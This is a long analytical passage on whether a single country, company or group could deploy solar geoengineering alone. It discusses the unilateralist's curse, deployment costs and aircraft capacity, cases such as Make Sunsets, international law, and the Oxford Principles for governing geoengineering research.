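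Suppose other governments share better rainfall models, and the government acting alone accepts that the true cost is 5. If it cares only about the common good, it will stop. If it cares mainly about its own citizens, it will carry on, because they still gain 3. To stop it, the others would have to threaten it, persuade it to accept a binding vote, or pay it more than 3, which would still leave them better off.

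But payment is a poor remedy for a mistake. If the other governments had misjudged the droughts and the programme would have helped the world, they would be paying to prevent something good. A self-interested government may also be mistaken about its own interests, for instance if the particles weaken its own monsoon, and then evidence might stop it. Other governments would therefore need to find out how far a deployer is mistaken and how far it wants something different, but the deployer has a reason to say that it is acting for everyone.

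### When one refusal is enough

In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel promised to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so Baldr had to stay. Bostrom and colleagues use the story to introduce unilateral spoiling, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. When any one actor can block an action, good actions happen too rarely.

The same mathematics applies to vetoes, with the sign reversed. Suppose each of twenty states can veto a policy that would benefit the world, with V* = +1, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly estimating that the policy would do harm. The chance that at least one of them vetoes it is 97%. With five veto holders, as in the United Nations Security Council, it is 58%. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some Security Council vetoes reflect national interests and others may reflect different estimates of the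 common good. For example, when the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would impede peace talks.

This is how inaction goes wrong under the curse. If solar geoengineering really would do more good than harm, a rule that every state must consent would nearly always prevent it, even if no state was selfish. Warming would continue because the most pessimistic government had misjudged the risks. People may find this kind of mistake easier to overlook than a reckless deployment, since nobody has visibly done anything. (Whether a state is entitled to a veto is a question of legitimacy, and the model has nothing to offer on it.)

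### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as the remedy. Actors who are trying to serve the common good, and who could each start or block something alone, should become less likely to do so, by enough that the group no longer acts too often or too rarely. The paper describes three ways to achieve this, suited to different circumstances.

The simplest remedy is collective deliberation, in which the actors share their data and reasoning. The nation that wanted to release aerosols might find an error in its rainfall projections, or the other nineteen might find errors in theirs. This can fail because people often still disagree after full briefings. Sometimes the information is also dangerous to share, as with a method for making a virus spread through the air. That is less of a problem for solar geoengineering, since rainfall projections can't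 be used as weapons.

Actors who can't communicate could still adjust their judgement, an approach Bostrom and colleagues call the meta-rationality model. An actor's choice makes a difference only if nobody else is going to act, so before acting it should ask how good the action is likely to be given that all the others have declined. Sensible bidders similarly bid less than their own estimate of an item's value.

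Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires if V* is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A lone actor should act on any estimate above 0, each of two actors only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. If four actors follow this rule, the chance that someone carries out a scheme worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%, while a scheme worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. But Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually make such calculations, and the value of a real policy is seldom a single number.

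*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, extends this reasoning. If everyone else acts on their own judgement, their inaction is evidence against acting, so a rational altruist would hold back. But if everyone holds back regardless of their judgement, inaction is no longer evidence, and each actor should trust its own judgement again. The solution is for actors with a favourable impression to act only some of the time. For example, if there are fifteen actors whose impressions are right 75% of the time, and who need to be more than 50% confident before they want the action to happen, each one with a favourable impression should act with a probability of about 15%.

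By the post's formulas, these fifteen would do something harmful about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all acted on their impressions, and would miss a good opportunity about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so rational caution helps, but much less than talking to one another. The post also cites a 2003 study of federal auctions, in which Hendricks and colleagues found that firms bid impressively rationally. But firms can learn from many auctions, while governments have no practice at cooling the planet.

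The remaining approach, moral deference, lets actors keep their own opinions but asks them to leave the decision to the group. Bostrom and colleagues summarise it as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule would help somewhat. If only the tallest person may decide, that person can still be wrong, but the bias towards action disappears because tall people are no more optimistic than others.

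The table applies the model to five actors under different rules.

| Who decides | Harmful scheme (V* = −1) goes ahead | Beneficial scheme (V* = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | over 99% |
| One actor, chosen arbitrarily | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All five pool their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Anyone may veto | under 1% | 42% |

Letting anyone act allows too many harmful schemes, while letting anyone veto blocks too many beneficial ones. If harmful and beneficial schemes are equally common, both rules lead to the wrong decision 29% of the time, which is worse than letting one arbitrary actor decide. Weitzman's three-quarters majority falls between a simple majority and a veto.

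Bostrom and colleagues suggest three more serious norms of deference. Actors could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote among those able to act, or imagine the result of such a vote if they can't hold one. Following existing law wouldn't help much with solar geoengineering, because without a binding treaty each company would obey its own country's law, and the decision would pass to whichever country had the most optimistic legislators.

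Actors can also create a new procedure. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for the work.

If only countries able to deploy solar geoengineering could vote on it, most voters would be countries that liked the idea, because those that judged it a bad one would probably never have built the aircraft. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem, as well as the case of a nation that wants to vote but intends to deploy whatever the result. They don't settle who should vote.

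### Objections from history and from existing institutions

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if everyone had followed the principle of conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so the principle seems to imply that he should have kept quiet. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle also seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call embarrassing for their argument.

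They offer several replies. People may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. If the American public had been included in the imagined vote, Ellsberg might have won it. And even if unilateral action has done more good than harm so far, that could be luck, or people may have been too deferential in other ways and the curse made up for it. If it was luck, actors should still adopt the principle, but if the curse was correcting for too much deference, adopting the principle could make things worse wherever that deference persists.

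Suppose that all twenty nations in the model underestimate the value of solar geoengineering by 2, perhaps because no politician wants to be blamed for a drought. If its true value is +1, a majority vote will almost certainly reject it, but there is a 97% chance that at least one nation goes ahead. If the true value is −1, that chance is only 3%. With this much pessimism, letting any nation act alone works very well. Governments today are reluctant to deploy, but this could be bias or good judgement, and we can't tell which by counting refusals.

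*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, argues that the pressure to conform is still strong. People defer to their friends and group, and dissenters risk losing money, promotion or their freedom. A general principle of conformity would add to this pressure and slow progress in most fields. Its examples of dissenters include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who made his colleagues wash their hands. The post concludes that opponents of an action should point to specific harms instead of invoking the curse.

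That seems right for most inventions, but the examples don't transfer well to solar geoengineering. Tubman and the slaveholders did not share a goal, so the model doesn't describe her situation. One reader made the same point in the comments about Galileo and Ellsberg. Semmelweis could have stopped the hand-washing the next day if it had done harm, but a country that had been masking 1 °C of warming could not stop suddenly without causing the termination effect. The post allows for special caution about sharing weapons technology, where it says the potential harms are already widely understood. For solar geoengineering, we know the kinds of harm to expect but not how large they would be.

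Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that it matters much where institutions already restrain people. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on to the next stage, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He thinks it very unlikely that a single city would start a geoengineering project over the objections of the rest of the world. States would negotiate at length, sharing their information and their estimates of the benefits, until all the powerful ones at least grudgingly agreed.

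But he makes exceptions for small risks of extreme harm, for poorly regulated areas and for new technologies, because institutions have had little chance to adapt to them. He says future artificial intelligence fits all three. Solar geoengineering appears to fit them too, since nobody has tried it on a large scale, no treaty was written for it and a sudden stop could be disastrous. His confidence about geoengineering therefore depends less on existing rules than on whether powerful states could and would stop a country that went ahead without them.

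## Whether one country or company could really act alone

Weitzman's model lets any country cool the planet, and Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that could. Very low early cost estimates made this plausible. Later estimates are higher, and researchers have since looked more closely at who could build the aircraft and who could keep them flying despite other governments' objections.

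### What it would cost

Weitzman cited a cost of roughly $8 billion a year, and others gave lower estimates. The World Economic Forum's *Are we at risk from rogue geoengineering?* (2013) reported that a small fleet of aircraft could put up a million tonnes of sulphur compounds a year for $1–2 billion, enough to offset about half of the warming so far. A 1992 review by the US National Academy of Sciences suggested that a basic system could be in full operation within a year or two of a decision, according to *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009). The Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, described solar geoengineering as something that "an island nation, or a billionaire greenfinger, could pay for". Vice's *With a Few Billion Dollars You Could Change the World's Weather Patterns* used the Maldives as its example of such a nation.

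Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner (2018) concluded that no existing aircraft could deliver the material, even with extensive modifications, but that a new high-altitude tanker would be neither technologically difficult nor prohibitively expensive to develop. They estimated a cost of about $1,500 per tonne delivered, or an average of $2.25 billion a year over the first 15 years. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) also gives their estimate of $3.5 billion for costs before the programme starts.

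A budget of $2.25 billion a year would pay for only a slow start. At $1,500 a tonne, it buys 1.5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, about a tenth of what the Royal Society thinks would keep the planet 1 °C cooler. At the same price per tonne, cooling by the full 1 °C would cost about $22 billion a year. *Cooling the Planet on Credit*, an article from the European Corporate Governance Institute, suggests $10–20 billion at scale. Physics World gives $43 billion for 1 °C of cooling with the aircraft that Smith and Wagner proposed. These estimates differ partly because the dose needed is uncertain.

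Better particles might not lower the cost much. *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (2026), a design study, sets a target of at most a few dollars per kilogram dispersed, including fuel, crew and the cost of the aircraft. Its particles would have to offset 2.5 watts per square metre, slightly more than the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added, which would take about 10 million tonnes a year. At $2 or $3 per kilogram, that is $20–30 billion a year. The larger of the study's two aircraft carries only 20 tonnes, so delivery would take half a million flights a year, or nearly 1,400 a day.

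The deployer would also have to keep paying. *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* prices programmes that run from 2035 to the end of the century, using three successive generations of tanker. None of these figures covers compensation for droughts abroad or defence of the fleet. According to a study led by Columbia University researchers and reported by The Debrief, the usual estimate of about $10 billion per degree also leaves out the effects of several actors injecting particles without coordinating.

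The Maldives could not pay for solar geoengineering, because its economy produces only about $7 billion a year. Bangladesh would have to spend roughly a third of its national budget. For the United States, the expense would be small compared with the $916 billion it spent on defence in 2023. A few of the richest people in the world could also afford several years of it, so cost alone doesn't rule out a billionaire acting alone.

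### Who could build the aircraft

The number of aircraft needed probably rules out one person acting alone. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, consider a programme that would make the planet 1 °C cooler by 2050 than it would otherwise have been. They don't think cooling this fast, at about 0.5 °C per decade, would be sensible, but they chose the scenario because some influential commentators are contemplating something similar. The programme would need between 1 million and 10 million tonnes of sulphur a year (a tonne of sulphur makes two tonnes of sulphur dioxide) and from under a hundred to several hundred specialised aircraft.

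Only a handful of companies make the large airframes or engines that solar geoengineering aircraft would need. Horton and colleagues trace these companies to ten states: the US, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany and the UK. The aircraft would also need bases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres, but this rules out few of the ten, if any, because six already have access to such bases and the others could probably arrange it.

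Aerospace firms depend on their governments for contracts and finance, so Horton and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that any firm would develop the tanker without at least tacit approval from its government. A billionaire who offered to pay for the aircraft could still find no firm willing to build it.

*Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, by Reynolds and Wagner, explores whether environmental groups and other non-state actors could cool the planet by launching very large numbers of small balloons. They considered a scheme involving a hundred million balloons technically feasible but unlikely, according to MIT Technology Review's *Climate activists with cheap balloons could create a DIY geoengineering nightmare*. The political scientist David Victor told the magazine that new laws would keep most people in North America and Europe from taking part, and that state-backed projects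 elsewhere were the more realistic risk.

### Why some scholars call unilateralism a myth

A country that can build the fleet must then keep it flying for decades while others object. Joshua Horton called the fear of unilateral geoengineering a myth in 2011, and his 2025 paper with Smith and Keith argues in more detail that most states would fail if they acted alone.

A solar geoengineering programme would be impossible to hide. Smith and Wagner calculate that it would need about 4,000 flights in the first year and 4,000 more each year after that, reaching 60,000 annually by year fifteen. Airliner-sized planes would fly from a network of international bases. Opponents would know enough to monitor the runways, block supplies of fuel and spare parts and, in an extreme case, bomb the bases.

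Horton and colleagues use the example of India, which has the aerospace industry and suffers from heat. But its pharmaceutical exports depend on ingredients from China, its armed forces depend on Russian equipment, and the US and China could both attack its digital infrastructure. Horton and colleagues think these dependencies would almost certainly stop an Indian programme if both countries objected. They think only the US and China could continue against strong opposition. This fits the finding about rogue players reported by the Salata Institute.

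They support the argument with three disputes from the Cold War. Both superpowers wanted scientific research in Antarctica to continue. In 1959 Argentina, Australia and Chile stopped resisting a treaty that set territorial claims aside, after the Soviets tacitly accepted it and the Americans publicly pressed the three countries. Both superpowers also wanted to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They banned their own in 1963, and France and China eventually stopped too. But the superpowers disagreed about Project West Ford, an American plan to put a belt of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The Soviets threatened to destroy the belt with needles orbiting the other way. The Americans completed the experiment in 1963 anyway, and communications satellites soon made the idea obsolete.

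The history of nuclear testing is weaker evidence than it seems that pressure could stop a country acting alone. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, 11 and 17 years after the superpowers signed their ban. If France had been cooling the planet by 0.5 °C per decade, it would have been masking more than half a degree of warming by the time it gave in. Anyone who forced it to stop abruptly would then have suffered the termination effect themselves, so pressure on a deployer has to work early. The United States also secretly helped France with underground testing, which let France give up atmospheric tests without giving up its weapons, but a country desperate for cooling has no such substitute.

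North Korea is an even harder case for the theory, because it shows that a poor state can defy both superpowers for a long time if it cares enough. It has kept up a nuclear weapons programme for two decades, despite sanctions that both the US and China voted for. Underground tests are easier to protect than daily flights by large, slow aircraft, though, and a country with nuclear weapons is dangerous to attack.

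Even if Horton and colleagues are right, "myth" is too strong a word, because two countries could still deploy solar geoengineering alone. Horton and colleagues also think no one can know in advance how a dispute between those two would end. If neither cared much about the question, the other eight would be freer to act.

### How a weaker country could still begin

The list of ten states assumes that a new kind of aircraft is needed, but a country that began injecting near the poles, where the stratosphere is lower, might not need one. Smith, in *Low altitude high latitude stratospheric aerosol injection*, uses a British climate model to run 41 short simulations with different altitudes, latitudes and seasons of injection, and considers it plausible that existing large jets could reach the stratosphere outside the tropics. Particles released so low would fall out sooner, so each degree of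 cooling would take more sulphur. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* also states that modified aircraft could serve for a polar programme, though not for a large planetary one.

Polar injection isn't cheap either. Smith said in Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024) that only the largest economies could afford the upfront capital costs. But one fleet could serve both poles, since each needs shading only in its own summer.

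A few countries could share the cost. *Climate Intervention at High Latitudes*, a fictional security scenario set in 2030, has Canada and the United Kingdom leading a consortium that proposes urgent injections over the Arctic to save sea ice and slow the melting of Greenland. The consortium wants to move fast but also seeks other countries' support. Such a group is a more realistic example of unilateral deployment than a lone billionaire. It is also more worrying in one way, because cooling only one hemisphere could shift tropical rainfall. The members would benefit from the sea ice, while farmers in the Sahel who had no part in the decision might face drought.

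A country can also gain from starting something it could not finish. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a paper on climate and asset prices, argues that a state suffering severe heat may have the means and incentive to act alone, and that a credible threat to do so could push others into deploying together first. The paper assumes low costs, so its argument fits India much better than the Maldives. The threat need not include a plan to fly for fifty years. If India launched a hundred flights and announced thousands more, other governments would have to decide quickly whether to punish it, negotiate or join in. Stopping a programme after only a few months would also do little harm, because it would have masked very little warming.

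No large country has tried solar geoengineering so far, although AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct costs at $1–10 billion a year and the benefits to a large country at at least tens of billions. It attributes this restraint to a lack of research. Governments don't know that the risks are small, and opposition from climate scientists and some environmental groups has made the research hard to fund. The cost range looks too low for large-scale cooling, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, doubt about the technology is holding governments back at present more than fear of the superpowers. Funding is now growing fast, so the doubt may not last.

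### Three groups that did not wait

In July 2012 the Californian businessman Russ George had a boat spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific off Haida Gwaii, an archipelago in British Columbia. This was ocean fertilisation, a different technique from solar geoengineering. Iron feeds plankton, which absorb carbon dioxide. The Haida village of Old Massett paid for the project, hoping for more salmon and an income from carbon credits. The project became widely known in October. Governments that belong to the London Convention and its Protocol, the treaties on dumping at sea, expressed grave concern, and Canadian officials searched the project's offices the following year. Supporters credited the iron with large salmon runs in 2013, but nobody could show that it had caused them.

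George's project shows that a small group can finish a release before any regulator notices, if one release is enough. It also shows that a group can ask the wrong people for permission. One village agreed to the experiment, but currents and fish could carry its effects across borders.

The balloon start-up Make Sunsets began in 2022, when its founder Luke Iseman launched balloons from Baja California, Mexico, carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide, without asking the Mexican government. In January 2023, soon after the launches became public, Mexico announced that it would prohibit such experiments, citing the lack of notice and consent. The company moved to Nevada. In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about the company's flights, though the agency's powers over them are unclear.

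In Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*, Iseman defended Make Sunsets by saying, "Nobody asked me whether I wanted to have runaway climate change." The technologist Nathan Myhrvold similarly told Vice that people already pollute the Earth unilaterally. Whether or not this excuses the company's flights, their main result was that Mexico announced a ban, which covered researchers who would have asked first as well as companies that would not.

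Stardust Solutions, a start-up that hopes to sell governments a particle for solar geoengineering, says it will not deploy anything on its own. It is also developing the means to disperse and monitor the particle, and aims to have the technology ready by about 2030. The Royal Society estimates that the equipment and infrastructure would take a decade or more, so a working planetary fleet probably will not exist by then, whatever Stardust achieves.

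So Stardust could not cool the planet without a state behind it. But it is developing its product before any public body has decided that the product should exist, and its investors will want customers. If it succeeds, a government could buy much of what would otherwise take years of its own research. Aircraft would still be the main constraint, which limits how much Stardust could help a country outside the ten.

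### How rivalry between states changes the picture

If Washington and Beijing can jointly stop almost anyone, much depends on whether they agree. Six articles in the Carnegie collection edited by Lazard try to infer from public information what several states and industries want from geoengineering. Their positions are still forming, but governments and companies increasingly appear to be seeking a strategic edge. Banks (2026) openly argues for a U.S. edge in *The National Security Case for U.S. Leadership in SRM Technology*.

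The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) describes four scenarios for 2036. More than 250 policymakers, scientists, campaigners and citizens helped to develop them, and 22 experts made a separate structured assessment. In all four, politics may drive decisions more than climate science, whether through rivalry, self-defence or anger about the cost of living. According to the report, states without their own expertise may also negotiate from a weaker position, even if they only want to prevent deployment.

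This gives governments that oppose deployment a reason to study it, and their rivals may mistake the study for preparation. Chip.pl's *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny* (2026), drawing on a report in Wired, describes a war game at Queen Mary University of London in which academics, military officers and former officials played governments, campaign groups and technology companies. The American and Chinese teams refused any rule that might limit their own research or help the other side. Reports of suspicious research flights then led to accusations, and the talks collapsed. Some of the suspicions were false, but the delegations left convinced that their rivals had secret programmes. News of climate disasters in later rounds hardly changed anyone's position, and the game ended without an agreement.

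One game with invited players is weak evidence of how likely this is, and the organisers don't present it as a forecast. But it shows that a race could start without anyone wanting to deploy. The Centre for Future Generations recommends independent monitoring of the atmosphere because supporters and opponents both benefit from knowing who is doing what. Such monitoring would have shown that the suspicions in the game were false.

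Rivalry also weakens the argument that weaker states can't act. India could not deploy if both superpowers opposed it, but it might if one of them protected it, and a superpower that wanted cooling without the blame might prefer that arrangement. Möller and Young argue in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* that researchers should plan for such competition, because climate models tend to assume a century of cooperation.

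Rivalry could also affect the amount of cooling. Horton (2026), in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics*, suggests that a country might deploy partly to display its power, as others once did with space programmes, and that this would make larger deployments more likely. In Weitzman's terms, the free driver would then overshoot even its own preferred climate. Use of aerosols as a weapon is a less likely danger. The Center for Climate & Security (2025) points out that armed forces want tools they can aim, and particles that spread around the globe would be hard to aim. The center also considered deployment far from imminent.

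### The law that a deployer would face

No treaty specifically governs solar geoengineering, so a deployer would face general rules and a few treaties on related subjects. Customary international law, which binds all states, requires each state to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm to other countries, and to assess serious risks beforehand. This rule covers companies indirectly, because their governments must supervise them.

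International law would be hard to enforce against a country that acted alone. A state that blamed the particles for a drought would have to prove they caused it, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority. Australia and New Zealand took France to that court over its nuclear tests, but after France announced in 1974 that it would stop testing in the atmosphere, the court closed the case without deciding whether the tests had been legal.

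The 1977 convention on environmental modification bans hostile uses of techniques that change the environment, so it doesn't cover a government that says it is cooling the planet for everyone's benefit. The ozone treaties restrict a list of chemicals that doesn't include sulphur dioxide. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity called on governments to avoid geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, except for small studies. The decision isn't binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. After George's iron release, members of the London Protocol adopted an amendment to regulate ocean fertilisation, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect, and it would not apply to the stratosphere.

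National law is patchy. A 1971 US law requires anyone who tries to modify the weather to report it to the federal government, but does not require permission. Tennessee and Florida have banned releases intended to alter the climate, but an operator can move elsewhere, as Make Sunsets did when it left Mexico. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences still lists several questions as open, including who should control outdoor research and use, and who should pay if they cause harm.

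The West Ford dispute led to a compromise, later included in the Outer Space Treaty, under which a state must consult others before an experiment in space that could interfere with their activities. The others have no veto, and nobody has ever formally invoked the rule. An equivalent rule for the stratosphere might have filled part of the gap, but none exists.

The United Nations Security Council could order sanctions against a deployer. But five of the ten states that could build the fleet are permanent members, and each can veto such an order. The five include the US and China, the only two countries that Horton and colleagues think could keep a programme going alone.

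## The Oxford Principles and what they require

In the absence of a treaty, academics have written their own rules for geoengineering. The most influential are the Oxford Principles, which five researchers sent to the British parliament in December 2009 in a five-page submission, *Memorandum on draft principles for the conduct of geoengineering research* (Rayner, Redgwell and colleagues, 2009). Steve Rayner studied the relationship between science and society at the University of Oxford. He wrote the memorandum with an international lawyer, an ethicist, a psychologist who worked on risk, and Tim Kruger, who was researching ways to make the ocean absorb more carbon dioxide.

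The Oxford Principles propose that governments should regulate geoengineering as a public good, that the public should take part in decisions about it, that researchers should disclose their plans and publish all their results, that independent bodies should assess the impacts, and that governance should be in place before anyone deploys it. They cover every kind of geoengineering, including methods that remove carbon dioxide from the air. They are mostly about research, although the last one concerns deployment.

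### How the principles spread

Rayner and his co-authors put cutting emissions first and saw geoengineering as something the world might resort to if the cuts failed. They argued that refusing to study it would not make its use less likely, and would only leave the people who used it knowing less about the risks. The first claim is doubtful, because if AI Impacts is right that a lack of research has held large countries back from deploying it, encouraging results would make deployment more likely. Research could still be worth doing despite this.

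In March 2010, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which had asked for evidence, published *The Regulation of Geoengineering*. The committee endorsed all five principles and asked for more detail on three of them. It declined to add the precautionary principle because it feared that doing so would halt research in countries that follow the rules. That same month, geoengineering researchers met at Asilomar, where recombinant DNA researchers had met in 1975. According to *The Economist*, those at the 2010 meeting "generally endorsed" the principles.

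The British government was less enthusiastic. In the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Government Response to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010), ministers welcomed the principles only as an outline that needed "more in-depth discussion". They also thought it premature for governments to negotiate regulations before anyone had agreed on the principles. Rayner and his co-authors nevertheless later wrote that the government had endorsed them. The University of Oxford's *Guiding the Governance of Climate Geoengineering RD&D, Using the Oxford Principles*, written to demonstrate the influence of the university's research, claims that the government accepted them as policy.

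After criticism in a *Nature* editorial that the principles did not tell researchers what to do, Rayner and colleagues replied in a longer explanation in 2013 that this was deliberate. The principles have to cover everything from computer models to planetary deployment, so researchers have to interpret them for each case, as courts do with the legal principle of due process. Researchers should be able to explain at every stage how they have interpreted and followed the principles.

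Rayner and colleagues also compare the Oxford Principles with the Belmont Principles, which protect people who take part in medical research in the United States. Review boards there use the three Belmont Principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) as a reference point when approving studies. The comparison works for the wording, but it makes the Oxford Principles look more binding than they are. American federal regulations require researchers on publicly funded studies to go before a review board, and nothing similar exists for geoengineering.

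### Who benefits and who has a say

Rayner and colleagues use "public good" more loosely than economists do, for whom it means something that everyone can use without using it up, such as the light from a lighthouse. Because all of humanity has an interest in a stable climate, Rayner and colleagues think the world should manage it jointly, for the benefit of all and with consideration for future generations. Private companies may develop and even operate the technology, but public bodies must regulate it in the public interest.

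The Oxford Principles leave open what "the benefit of all" means. Suppose that a programme is worth 30 to a hot country and costs a drought-prone one 10. If everyone must benefit equally, the programme fails. If nobody may end up worse off, the hot country has to pay the other at least 10. Under the weaker Kaldor-Hicks test, the hot country only has to be able to pay the 10 out of its gain, even if it pays nothing. Rayner and colleagues mention all these readings without choosing one. In the hotter of the two worked examples based on Weitzman's model, the free driver would pass only the Kaldor-Hicks test unless it paid compensation, because the world as a whole did better than under inaction but two of the five countries did worse.

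One witness, the governance specialist John Virgoe, asked the committee which public the principle referred to, since some populations might gain from warming and would not want anyone to reverse it. David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, argued that companies would have to pay for much of the work on carbon removal and might not do so without patents. The committee agreed that any limit on patents must not put investors off.

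In a second memorandum, the Oxford group allowed patents but called for a presumption against exclusive control by any person or company. In some cases this might mean refusing to patent a discovery, as the Human Genome Project did. On this reading, Stardust could patent its particle, but a regulator might have to make the company license it on fair terms.

Public participation is the principle most relevant to unilateral action, and the most heavily qualified. Under it, researchers should, wherever possible, "notify, consult, and ideally obtain the prior informed consent of" the people their work affects, so consent is only an ideal. Rayner and his co-authors add that injecting aerosols into the stratosphere "will likely require global agreement", but they don't explain whose agreement would count as global.

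The value behind this principle is legitimacy, which Rayner and colleagues base on the all-affected principle, the view that those affected by a decision should have a say in it. They don't settle who counts as affected. A farmer whose rain fails clearly does. Someone who thinks people have no business dimming the sun might too, but counting moral and cultural objections would greatly enlarge the group with a say and make decisions harder to reach. They do insist that researchers consider the views of everyone an outdoor experiment might directly affect. Companies and governments have often placed hazardous technology near disadvantaged people, and geoengineering tests should not repeat this.

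The Oxford Principles also allow for different kinds of consent in different societies. Some societies expect each person to agree explicitly, while others may infer consent from what people buy. In others, people who accept an authority count as consenting to its decisions, even those they dislike. This last kind of consent is very weak, because a woman who marched against a test could count as having consented to it if she accepts the government that approved it.

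In 2010 the committee asked whether, and how, the people affected could veto or change a test. Three years later, Rayner and colleagues answered that it was neither possible nor desirable to settle this in advance. Their position is reasonable, because a village beside a balloon launch has a very different claim from a country downwind of a planetary programme, and giving everyone a veto would let the most pessimistic decide. But leaving the question open also means that one team could stop at the first objection, another could go ahead after a few public meetings, and both could say they had followed the principle.

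### What researchers must publish and who checks it

The openness principle is the strictest of the five. Researchers should disclose their plans before they start and publish all their results, including negative ones, for computer simulations as well as outdoor tests. Rayner and colleagues had in mind drug companies that withheld unfavourable trials when applying for licences. They also argue on moral grounds that telling people about a decision acknowledges their moral status, even if they have no direct say in it. People whom researchers don't inform risk being exploited or, at best, treated with well-meant disrespect.

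Rayner and colleagues allow no exception for national security. They accept that publishing can help someone with bad intentions, and discuss two papers on a mutated bird flu virus. An American advisory board first recommended that *Nature* and *Science* remove details of the methods, in case terrorists used them, and then supported publishing revised versions that included the methods. Rayner and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to restrict publication.

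The committee went further, and wanted disclosure to be "unqualified" and to include any modelling behind a test. Jason Blackstock, a researcher on international governance, told it that secret work would make other countries suspect a bid for control and start closed programmes of their own. The teams in the London war game behaved in much this way. But the government reserved the right to make exceptions for security, commercial rights and personal confidentiality, while promising that they would be rare. The commercial exception matters most today because, unlike the original principle, it would give a company such as Stardust a reason not to publish.

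An independent body should then assess the impacts of the research, so that the people who want a project to succeed don't judge its dangers. Where the effects could cross borders, the assessment should go through regional or international institutions. It should cover social and economic effects as well as environmental ones, including the risk of lock-in, where a technology becomes hard to abandon because money and careers depend on it. An assessment could also help decide who is liable if something goes wrong.

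Rayner and colleagues leave three questions for later: whether the assessors should include lay people or only scientists who declare their interests, which impacts count, and how much investigation is enough before work may begin. They do mention one technique that software companies and armed forces use, in which one team develops a system while another looks for its flaws.

The principle has another gap because it calls for an assessment of what the research might do, but not of the harm warming will do without it. David King told the committee that a fair assessment must compare an intervention with the temperature rise it would offset, for example 3.5 °C. The committee accepted this and asked for an agreed way of assessing the impact of global warming as well. Rayner and colleagues did not include such a comparison in their 2013 account, although they wrote in their conclusion that research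 could be of great benefit if it helped to avert climate impacts on millions of people.

### Governance before deployment

Under the last principle, people should make decisions about deployment only with "robust governance structures already in place", and should use existing rules and institutions where they can. Rayner and colleagues say explicitly that the principle does not advocate deployment, and a decision never to deploy would need the same structures.

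The fifth principle, governance before deployment, is based on accountability. Anyone who governs geoengineering must consult, disclose and accept independent assessment, as the other principles demand. Rayner and colleagues add a right to appeal and a way of compensating people whom deployment makes worse off. They don't say how strong a governance structure has to be to count as robust, or which institution should run it. Methods with effects across borders might need new treaties or reformed international bodies. No binding framework deals with solar geoengineering, so a government that followed the principle could not deploy it at present.

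The line between research and deployment is also blurred. Rayner and colleagues point out that showing whether a method works might require a test so large and long that it would amount to deployment. If floods like those in Pakistan in 2011 happened during such a test, people would probably blame the test. Aerosol injection is a good example, since its effect on surface temperature could take decades to detect. Because a test of this kind would itself be deployment, the principle has to apply before the test starts.

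The committee would allow small tests that followed internationally agreed principles, had negligible or predictable effects on the environment and had no effects across borders. Any test that affected the climate would need an international framework. It opposed even a short ban on testing, partly because a ban might drive researchers to work in secret.

### Stage gates

Rayner and colleagues propose stage gates to put the principles into practice. A project moves from an idea to computer models, laboratory work, small outdoor experiments, field trials and possibly deployment. Before each step, the researchers write a protocol explaining how they will meet all five principles. A competent outside body questions the researchers and must be able to withhold permission until it is satisfied with their answers.

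Who reviews the research depends on the stakes. A university ethics committee might be enough for a computer model, but an outdoor experiment might go to the public funder or a specially appointed panel. If the effects could cross a border, the panel should include representatives of every country that might be affected. The reviewers can demand changes that reduce the risk and ask whether the researchers could reverse the proposed step. Rayner and colleagues think that a law regulating computer models would be excessive, but that voluntary rules would be too weak for large field tests.

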